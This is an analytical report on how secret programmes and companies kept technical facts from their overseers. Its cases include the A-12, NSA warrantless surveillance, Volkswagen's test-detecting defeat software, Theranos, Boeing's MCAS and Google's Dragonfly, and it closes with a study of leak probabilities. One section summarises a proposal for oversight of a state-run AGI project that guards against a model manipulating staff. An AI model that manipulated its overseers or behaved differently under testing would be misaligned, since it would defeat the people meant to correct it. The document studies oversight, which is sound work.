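According to GAO, Congress's audit office, Cheney told Congress on 26 April that the companies would complete development within the ceiling. On 31 May the Navy ordered six aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day the companies admitted that the first flight would be late, that they could not absorb the overrun and that the aircraft would miss some specifications. Cheney declined to ask Congress for more money, and the Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991. By then the Navy expected development to cost $7.5 billion, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation*, so Christle's estimate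 had, if anything, been too low.

The Navy's own inquiry, which the lawyer Chester Paul Beach completed in November 1990, found that the existing controls would have exposed the problems if officials had operated them properly. Drawing on that inquiry, Abba writes that the contractors' cost systems were excellent and analysts read the trends correctly, but managers did not rely on their reports. One admiral suppressed bad cost news so it would not distract a senior official from approving the next stage. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the Navy Secretary blamed errors of judgement rather than the procurement system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* lists excessive secrecy as one of several causes, along with overoptimistic contractors and officials reluctant to challenge their superiors.

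The special access rules kept the Pentagon's best cost analysts from seeing anything for the first 26 months of the contract. The rules don't explain what happened over the next two months, when the warning had reached everyone up to Cheney, but they did make it easier to dismiss. Betti told investigators that he thought Christle was very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new only because the rules had kept him out. Earlier access might still not have been enough, since the comptroller's staff had foreseen trouble in 1989 and lost the argument.

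The Navy's inquiry found that Betti had acted appropriately, but the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that he should have made the Navy or the contractors show what was wrong with Christle's figures. That criticism seems fair, because Betti had three weeks to ask before Cheney testified. He resigned in December 1990.

The inspector general also described a security rule that gave a contractor control over its overseers' notes. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited the General Dynamics plant in Fort Worth and had to hand in their notes for a security review before leaving. One set went missing, and the company then decided that those notes had contained nothing classified.

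### The President's Surveillance Program

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some communications into and out of the United States without the special court order normally required by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The programme therefore ran beside an established system of court-supervised surveillance, and most of the court's judges did not know about it. Of the three American cases, it comes closest to an undisclosed parallel programme. Congress later ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review it, and they published the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

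Legal advice on such programmes comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers normally review each other's drafts rigorously. The White House admitted only one of them, John Yoo, to the surveillance programme. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned from the press that Yoo had worked on it. From October 2001 until Yoo left in May 2003, only two other Justice Department officials outside the FBI had access. One was the attorney general, John Ashcroft, who approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme.

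Several people took comfort from approvals they could not examine. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, said Ashcroft's signature assured him the programme was lawful. The NSA's general counsel asked to read the legal opinion behind it but was refused, according to emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), a blogger's notes on a draft report by the agency's inspector general. Instead, the vice president's counsel read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line.

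The programme was renewed about every 45 days, and CIA analysts wrote the threat assessments that supported each renewal. At first, the analysts did not know what the assessments were for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph recommending surveillance under the programme. He recalled that a senior White House official had first given him the text.

The White House was much less strict with the people who ran the programme. Hayden began by briefing 80 to 90 people in a conference room. By January 2007, a year after newspapers exposed part of the programme, 3,000 people had received briefings, according to emptywheel.

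The wider review began when Yoo left. Patrick Philbin, who replaced him on the programme, persuaded the vice president's counsel to let in Jack Goldsmith, who had taken over Bybee's job. The two found serious gaps in Yoo's legal reasoning. Yoo had argued that Congress had not clearly meant the 1978 act to restrict surveillance in wartime. But the act lets the government wiretap without a warrant for 15 days after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress had considered wartime and set a limit. Yoo had mentioned neither that provision nor *Youngstown* (1952), a leading Supreme Court case on how the constitution divides power between the president and Congress.

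In March 2004 Goldsmith, Philbin and the deputy attorney general, James Comey, found that Yoo's memoranda did not accurately describe some of the NSA's activities and so could not justify them, even if the reasoning was sound. The inspectors general concluded that Ashcroft had approved the programme for two and a half years under a "misimpression" of what the NSA was doing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*. Documents leaked in 2013 indicate that the main dispute was over the bulk collection of data about internet messages.

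Comey, who was standing in for the hospitalised Ashcroft, refused to approve the next renewal. Bush renewed the programme without the Justice Department's agreement. Several senior officials considered resigning, and Bush then agreed to change the programme.

The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the limits on access had prevented an adequate legal review in the programme's earliest phase. The limits also caused problems later, because the department gave no lawyers who handled terrorism prosecutions access until mid-2004. Until then, nobody with the right expertise could judge whether defendants had a right to see evidence from the programme. The NSA's inspector general found no sign that staff had intentionally misused the programme. Wider access did not lead to immediate correction. Philbin first raised concerns with Ashcroft in August 2003, but he and Goldsmith advised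 Ashcroft to keep approving the renewals during the months of review that followed.

### How Congress learns of special access programmes

Section 119 of title 10 of the US Code now requires the Defense Secretary to report each year on special access programmes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The report describes each programme and gives its main milestones, its cost so far and its expected cost. The Pentagon must also notify the committees 30 days before it starts a new programme.

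The Secretary can leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. Officials call these programmes "waived". The Secretary must then give the missing information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. At most about a dozen people receive it, usually in person and without their staff. A separate law covers the intelligence committees and lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each house and on each intelligence committee.

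It is doubtful that such small groups can oversee anything. The White House and Hayden briefed four members of Congress on the surveillance programme in October 2001, and the NSA counted 17 briefings for members and staff before the press exposed the programme in December 2005. Hayden said nobody at the briefings ever suggested stopping it. But in July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote a letter to the vice president and kept a copy in a safe. In it he said he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was not a lawyer or a technician and could not consult anyone who was.

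Even what these members said is disputed. On 10 March 2004, while the Justice Department was refusing to approve the programme, the White House briefed the eight leaders. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, later testified that they had agreed the programme should continue. Rockefeller and two others who attended denied this.

### Did the secrecy pay for itself?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the Manhattan Project. The United States was at war, it feared that Germany was also building a bomb, and a Senate hearing on Hanford would have revealed the site to the enemy. Secrecy can also help a project move quickly. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, less than three years after the Air Force ordered it, and the government did not acknowledge it until 1988. The A-12 and the surveillance programme are famous partly because they went wrong, so they don't show how often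 secret projects go wrong.

These cases do show that keeping out an enemy and keeping out an overseer are separate decisions. Admitting Christle's office would have added a handful of Pentagon analysts to a project that already involved two large companies. Admitting Bybee and a few colleagues would have added little to the risk Hayden took when he briefed a roomful of people. In both cases, the extra risk of a leak seems small compared with the harm from the errors those people would probably have caught.

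Whether Truman's committee should have been told is harder to judge, because it had a staff and held public hearings. But Stimson could have briefed Truman alone in 1943 and let one cleared investigator check the accounts. The members of Congress he did brief kept the secret, though they were too few to show that a larger group would have.

Secrecy can also make a project's results less useful. The FBI had to send leads from the surveillance programme to its field offices without revealing where they came from, which frustrated the agents following them up. Agents told the inspectors general that even the possibility of a useful lead made the work worthwhile, WBUR (2009) reported. According to a New York Times summary reproduced by Nancy Pelosi's office (2009), the programme's overall effectiveness remained unclear.

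### Proposals for a state-run AI project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse draws on expert interviews and practice in other dangerous industries to consider how to make such a project safer. She takes no position on whether it should exist.

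Under her plan, technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model's effective compute had increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a predefined list. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in method, so it tracks a model's likely ability better than raw FLOP. The bar for reporting a capability would be well below the bar for stopping work. Reports would go to a board, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.

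For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by going to one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Those who asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse this power, but expects the approval requirement to limit the damage.

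The Manhattan Project had a similar shortcut, but its purpose was to prevent delays. Groves later said that anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly. Staff at Oak Ridge could not have used such a line to report the danger from stored uranium, because they did not know the danger existed.

Hastings-Woodhouse models her procedure for dissent on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. Three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, examine a technical objection and decide whether it is right. A representative can speak for an objector who wants to stay anonymous, and the objector can appeal. She prefers this to a channel that merely passes concerns upwards. The A-12 case supports her view, because Christle's warning reached his superiors but nobody had to resolve the conflict between his figures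 and the Navy's. She also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, since it is unclear whether existing law covers people who use dissent channels. The law does protect contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but that may be hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute.

The plan has not been tried, and its channels help only people who are already inside. Bybee could not have objected to legal opinions that he did not know existed. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal power to block new training runs, and wants its members to be technical experts who can judge the evidence themselves. Such a board would be much stronger than eight members of Congress without staff, and it could do some of the work of the outside evaluators whom AI companies have promised to admit. But if the project's leaders decide who gets clearance, they can still choose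 which experts the board hears from. The board and the auditors would therefore need their own power to admit people. The security services should be able to object to a named person, but not to the review itself.

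## How did companies keep technical work from regulators?

The Navy could keep cost analysts away from the A-12 by classifying it. Companies that sell cars, blood tests or airliners cannot classify their products, and regulators usually have some right to examine them. Volkswagen, Theranos and Boeing still left regulators unaware of important facts about products the regulators were checking. At Google, managers kept part of a search project from the company's own privacy staff.

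| Company | Who was checking | What they relied on | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | US and Californian environmental regulators | A standard laboratory test and the company's description of its engines | Software that weakened the emission controls outside the test |
| Theranos | State and federal laboratory inspectors | A guided visit and periodic test samples | Unreliable machines in a second laboratory |
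| Boeing | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Certification work, much of it done by Boeing employees | How a flight-control system could behave after a sensor failed |
| Google | Its own privacy and security staff | An internal review before launch | The use of Chinese people's searches to build a censored search engine |

### Volkswagen's emissions software

To sell a new car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own. The manufacturer must submit the results of a standard emissions test and describe and justify every device that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. A device that weakens the controls in ordinary driving without a permitted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage, is a "defeat device"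 under US law, and the EPA will not certify a car that has one.

Volkswagen admitted in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017, that it had fitted defeat devices and hidden them. In 2006 the people developing its new diesel engine realised that they could not meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and still attract enough buyers. They had engineers write software that recognised the official test and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. About 590,000 of the cars went on sale in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

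Volkswagen's cars passed the official test, but the employees who certified that the cars met American emissions standards knew that they did not. The employees also left the software out of their description of the engines. American regulators already retested about 15 per cent of vehicles, according to the ICCT (2015), but repeating the test would not have revealed the deception. The test followed a published pattern of speeds on laboratory rollers, which the software could recognise each time.

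Six Volkswagen supervisors, all below the company's management board, took part in the deception. When engineers objected in the autumn of 2006, the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012 engineers explained the software to two other supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The bad news reached people with the power to act on it, so structural secrecy does not explain these events. How much further up the news went is still in dispute. US prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, and he denies wrongdoing.

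The evidence that exposed Volkswagen came from a small outside study. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, asked engineers at West Virginia University to test European diesel cars on American roads. The award was about $69,000, according to West Virginia University (2019).

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars that regulators had certified to the same NOx limit, about 0.043 grams per kilometre. They first checked each car for faults and found none. They then fitted portable equipment to measure the exhaust as the car moved, and drove five California routes covering motorways, city streets and mountain roads. One car also made a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. CARB's laboratory ran the standard test on two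 of the three.

| Car | NOx on the five routes | NOx in the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| A, with a catalyst that traps NOx | 15–35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B, with a system that treats the exhaust with urea | 5–20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| C, also with a urea system | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads | No result reported |

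These figures imply that car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. A cold engine could not explain the gap, because the road tests began with the engine warm, when emissions should be lower. Thompson and colleagues did not claim to have found cheating, and they warned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesels in general. Car B met the limit when cruising on flat motorway, so hills and driving style remained a possible innocent explanation. The university's news service, WVU Today (2015), later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. According to the plea agreement, their emissions reached up to about 40 times the limit, slightly above the range in the study's summary.

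Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Within weeks they prepared a presentation for a supervisor on the fines the company might face if regulators found the software. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October employees gave CARB false explanations, including driving patterns, and the company kept offering repairs that did not address the real cause. It told regulators that one software update would improve the cars, without mentioning that the update also made the defeat device better at recognising a test.

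CARB ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. It could also refuse to let Volkswagen sell its 2016 models, and this threat seems to have mattered as much as the measurements. With those sales at stake, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015. An employee ignored the script and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently during a test. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September, sixteen months after the study came out.

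Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, and the court accepted the plea agreement, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The company paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of about $11 billion it had already agreed to spend on compensating owners and offsetting pollution. It also had to accept an independent monitor for up to three years. The Justice Department chose the monitor from candidates Volkswagen proposed and could reject them all.

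### Theranos's two laboratories

Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes in 2003, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. An American laboratory that tests patients' blood must hold a federal certificate and admit inspectors, normally every two years. It must also analyse samples sent by an outside body, exactly as it would patients' samples. A different agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews medical devices before they go on sale, but it had long chosen not to enforce that requirement for tests a laboratory designs and uses itself. Theranos kept its machines in its own laboratory, so it could start testing the public in 2013 without first showing the FDA that they worked.

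According to *Bad Blood* (2018) by John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed Theranos, the company put ordinary commercial analysers in one laboratory and its own device, the Edison, in another. A state inspector saw only the commercial analysers and found minor problems. Former employees also told Carreyrou that when outside samples arrived to check the laboratory's accuracy, Theranos ran them on commercial analysers, even for tests it performed on the Edison for patients. The company denied breaking the rules. If the former employees were right, both checks examined other manufacturers' machines. Similarly, IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha had accurately checked only the part of the site they could visit.

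The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices fraud against investors, alleged in 2018 that Theranos's own analyser performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests on its menu. Theranos ran most of the rest on commercial machines, some of which it had modified. The SEC alleged that Elizabeth Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, knew this while telling investors otherwise. Many laboratory staff knew because they ran the machines. The board also oversaw the company, but James Mattis, a retired general on the board, testified at Holmes's trial that he had not known how much Theranos relied on other companies' equipment.

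Federal inspectors arrived in September 2015 with the same legal powers as before, but this time they had a former employee's complaint to follow up. In January 2016 their agency told Theranos that practices at its California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. The company voided two years of Edison results. In July the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from running any laboratory for two years. Theranos closed in 2018.

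In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. Another jury convicted Balwani on both sets of charges. Holmes received a sentence of more than 11 years and Balwani nearly 13, and an appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025. Neither was charged with deceiving the laboratory inspectors. The heaviest penalties were therefore for breaching a duty to be honest with customers and investors, which a company that raised no outside money and served no patients would not have owed.

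### Boeing's flight-control software

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta before the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019 another faulty reading triggered it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

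Boeing had to show the FAA that the 737 MAX met safety rules before airlines could fly it. Authorised representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA allowed to judge compliance on its behalf, did much of the checking. One part of the FAA reviewed the design, while another decided what training pilots would need. Boeing wanted as little new training as possible because that would make the MAX cheaper for airlines to adopt.

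The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed. It also kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA that, as it knew, the warning that the two relevant sensors disagreed did not work on most of them. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator, a result he considered catastrophic.

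The committee also found that using Boeing's own staff as reviewers had weakened the FAA's oversight. In 2013 one of these reviewers, known as authorised representatives, agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and extra training. In 2016 a representative raised a concern with Boeing engineers about MCAS activating repeatedly and relying on faulty sensor data, but the concern did not reach the FAA.

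Some of these findings support a charge of concealment better than others. The committee acknowledges that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, so withholding it was not a breach, however serious the consequences. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. Boeing acknowledged mistakes and said it had made fundamental changes, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

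There is also good evidence that few people at Boeing or the FAA understood the whole system. The committee itself found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. In 2019 a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that Boeing had never assessed MCAS as a complete system in its certification documents. Boeing said the same year that its engineers had found the fault in the sensor warning in 2017 and judged it harmless, and that senior managers had learned of it only after the first crash.

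During development, Boeing extended MCAS to work at low speeds. According to the Justice Department's 2021 agreement with the company, two of its technical pilots misled the FAA group that set training requirements about this change, while other Boeing employees disclosed it to the FAA staff reviewing the design. In November 2016 one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, saw the system's new behaviour in a simulator and told a colleague that he had lied to regulators "unknowingly". Prosecutors argued that he then deliberately kept the change from the training group. A jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

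Structural secrecy can explain why Forkner learned late about a change his own company had made, but not why Boeing kept delivering aircraft with a warning that some of its staff knew was broken. Concealment and confusion probably both contributed, and the confusion made it much harder to prove that any one person had concealed anything.

The criminal case against the company ended without a conviction, as the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts:

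- **January 2021:** The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to defer the prosecution.
- **May 2024:** The department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.
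- **May 2025:** The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.
- **November 2025:** O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request. According to FlightGlobal, he agreed with the victims' lawyers that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed for public safety.
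- **March 2026:** The appeals court rejected the families' challenges. It held that the department had respected their rights as victims, and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal.

The Justice Department can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement. But it has less control over Boeing's reforms than it had over Volkswagen's, because it chose Volkswagen's monitor.

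### Google's Dragonfly project

Dragonfly was a search engine that Google planned to launch in China. It would have removed results on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. The project did not need an American regulator's approval and may not have broken any law, but Google's own procedures required legal, privacy and security staff to review every new product before launch. These reviewers did not work for Dragonfly's managers, so they could oversee the project, though only company policy gave them the right to do so.

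The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) draws on four people who worked on Dragonfly, only one of whom, the engineer Yonatan Zunger, gave his name. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began discussing the project in 2016, and Google briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 staff. Managers warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with other colleagues. Zunger said teams within the project could communicate only through the office of Scott Beaumont, Google's head in China, even about technical matters.

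Zunger's task was to write the privacy review for Google's Dragonfly project. He and a handful of privacy and security colleagues warned that Google would become part of China's system of policing and surveillance, and would find it almost impossible to refuse official requests for users' data. They planned to present this to Pichai. The meeting was postponed several times and took place in June 2017, but nobody told the reviewers, so they missed it. Zunger believed this was deliberate. Beaumont did not respond to The Intercept, and Google declined to answer its questions. Caesar Sengupta, another executive on the project, denied on Twitter that anyone had sidelined privacy and security (Gallagher, 2018, *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*).

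The reviewers knew that Dragonfly existed, but not that its engineers were studying searches people in China had typed into 265.com, a web directory Google owned. The engineers used these searches to learn which results the Chinese authorities would block. Privacy staff normally had to review any such analysis, but they learned of this one from a press report in August 2018, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018). They confronted the managers, and Google withdrew the data. Two sources said losing the data had effectively ended the work, because engineers could not make the results accurate without it.

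The privacy team may deserve less credit than that account implies. By then Google also faced staff protests, criticism from senators and human rights groups, and a trade war that had slowed its talks with Chinese officials. In December 2018 Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans "right now" to launch the search engine, and in July 2019 another executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project. Even so, the reviewers could get the data withdrawn once they knew about it, but they had lacked any way to find out that the engineers were using it.

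### What the reforms changed

After the Volkswagen scandal, regulators began to test cars in ways that were harder for software to detect. The EPA told manufacturers in September 2015 that it would add tests under driving conditions it would not announce in advance. Since September 2017, the European Union has required new types of car to pass a test on public roads as well as the laboratory test. The road test uses portable equipment like that used in the West Virginia study. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, but the EU cut this to 1.43 times for new types from 2020.

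A European working group was already preparing a road test a year before Volkswagen's admission (ICCT, 2014). The scandal that followed probably helped the reform pass, since it showed how little a laboratory result could reveal. The road test still applies only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so it narrows but does not close the gap between testing and ordinary use.

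The US Congress responded to the 737 MAX crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. They must also report any failure they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results. Boeing would now have to describe MCAS much more fully and could no longer withhold a simulator result like the 10-second one. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on new safety-critical features.

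The act still let company employees serve as reviewers, but it gave the FAA more say over who they were and made it an offence for managers to interfere with their work. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised these employees in a way that made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still punish them, for example through decisions about pay.

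The FDA tried to close the gap that had let Theranos use its machines on patients without prior review. In 2024 it issued a rule to extend its control in stages to tests that laboratories design for themselves. Laboratories objected that the cost would force them to drop useful tests, especially for rare diseases. A federal judge struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that Congress had not given the agency this power, and the FDA withdrew it that September. Inspectors can still examine these laboratories, but in most cases the FDA does not check that a laboratory's new test works before patients receive the results.

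Dragonfly led to no comparable change in the law. Google's privacy reviewers still depend on a procedure that the company wrote and can change.

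## What brought hidden programmes to light, and after how long?

Google's privacy staff learned from the press how Dragonfly's engineers were using people's searches. The table compares that case with nine others. "Exposed" means the year a reliable account first reached the overseer or the public. Overseers knew that the A-12 and the 737 MAX existed, so the dates for those two refer to the facts that stayed hidden from overseers.

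| Case | Began | Exposed | Years | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | The government's own announcement |
| Biopreparat | Mid-1970s | 1989 | About 14 | A defector |
| Brazil's secret nuclear work | 1979 | 1987–90 | 8–11 | Press leaks, then admissions under civilian governments |
| Iraq's enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | About 10 | Defeat in war, then inspections |
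| A-12 cost overrun | 1988 | 1990 | 2 | A review that let the cost analysts in |
| President's Surveillance Program | 2001 | 2005 | 4 | Insiders who spoke to the press |
| Volkswagen's software | 2006 | 2015 | 9 | Independent road tests |
| Theranos's unreliable tests | 2013 | 2015 | 2 | Former employees |
| Boeing's change to MCAS | 2016 | 2018 | 2 | A fatal crash |
| Google's Dragonfly | 2016 | 2018 | 2 | Insiders who spoke to the press |

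Other dates would also be reasonable for some of these cases. Biopreparat's secret lasted about 17 years if it ended with Yeltsin's admission in 1992, and Volkswagen's lasted eight if it ended when the road tests were published. Iran and North Korea are not included because it is harder to say when their enrichment work began.

Insiders exposed the secret in four of the ten cases: Biopreparat, the surveillance programme, Theranos and Dragonfly. A Volkswagen employee also helped expose that company's secret by ignoring the script for the meeting with Californian regulators.

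Routine inspection ended none of these programmes, even though inspectors visited Tuwaitha and Theranos and regulators retested cars. Inspectors did much better after events such as a lost war or a former employee's complaint had revealed where to look.

Foreign intelligence did not end any of the ten programmes either, though spies sometimes knew a great deal. The Soviet Union had reports on the bomb project from 1941, and American analysts understood the Brazilian military's role by 1985. But an intelligence service works for its own government, which may keep quiet to protect a source or avoid a quarrel. Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant near Qom, comes closest to exposure by intelligence, since Iran declared it just before Western governments announced that they knew about it.

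The table's main weakness is that it can include only programmes that somebody exposed. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen takes up David Coady's point that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, however many there are. The share of hidden programmes that come to light is therefore unknown. The recent cases are also biased towards short secrets. A programme that began in 2016 and will stay hidden for 20 years cannot be in the table yet, so the two-year figures for Boeing and Google are weak evidence of how long companies can usually keep a secret.

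Exposure can also come too late to matter. Volkswagen had been selling the cars for years before it confessed. A training run of 10^26 FLOP could finish in a few months, far less time than the shortest period in the table.

### A formula for leaks

In Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, David Robert Grimes of the University of Oxford tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. His formula for a group of constant size is:

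L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

- p is the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, deliberately or by accident.
- N is the number of people who know the secret.
- t is the number of years.
- L is the probability that the secret has come out by then.

If each of N people has probability p of leaking in a given year, all of them keep quiet that year with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this chance as the average number of leaks a year and assumes that leaks arrive at random at that rate. The chance of at least one leak within t years is then L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

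To estimate p, Grimes used three scandals. PRISM was an NSA programme for collecting internet users' data, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards:

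| Scandal | People | Years | Lowest value of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Putting the people and years back into the formula reproduces all three values. Grimes used the lowest, to be as generous as possible to the conspirators. Over five years, the lowest and highest values give very different chances of exposure:

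| People who know | With p from PRISM | With p from the FBI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 30,000 | 44% | 99% |

Rounding PRISM's p to 4 in a million changes the 44 per cent to 43, which is a small change compared with the difference between the two columns. At Grimes's own preferred p, a group of 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach even odds of exposure. This does not support his conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable".

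The paper also contained a mathematical error. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) noticed that some of the paper's curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time, even though a secret cannot become unexposed. Grimes had applied a formula for a constant leak rate to groups whose members gradually die or leave. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the rate at the end of the period with the sum of the rates throughout it. The formula for a group of constant size did not change.

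That formula still has a smaller problem. It uses a probability as the average number of leaks per year, and because a probability cannot exceed 1, the average can never be more than one leak a year, even if a million people know. The chance of exposure therefore cannot reach 95 per cent in less than about three years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used weeks instead of years and found that a plot involving 886,640 drug company staff would reach 95 per cent in 45 weeks. The yearly formula gives about three years for the same plot. The choice of unit makes little difference for smaller groups. For 30,000 people over five years, a formula without this flaw gives 46 per cent instead of 44.

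### Testing the assumptions

The formula treats each person's decision to leak as independent, but colleagues share the same managers, threats and loyalties. Suppose that nobody ever leaks in nine organisations out of ten, and that people in the tenth leak at ten times Grimes's rate. The average p is unchanged, but the chance that at least one of 30,000 people in a randomly chosen organisation leaks within five years falls from 44 per cent to about 10 per cent. An outsider who knows only the average could badly overestimate how likely a large staff is to expose a secret.

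Hagen shows that one leak is often not enough to expose a programme, although the formula assumes that it is. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who had worked at the NSA, also tried to raise the alarm. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. At Tuskegee, a group that included Public Health Service employees sent an editorial condemning the study to two national newspapers, which did nothing with it.

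This objection weakens Grimes's estimate of p less than it seems to, because he counted the years until the leak that succeeded, so his p already allows for some people whom nobody believed. The objection matters more when someone applies that p to a different project. Snowden could copy documents that proved his claims, but an employee with only a recollection will find it harder to persuade anyone.

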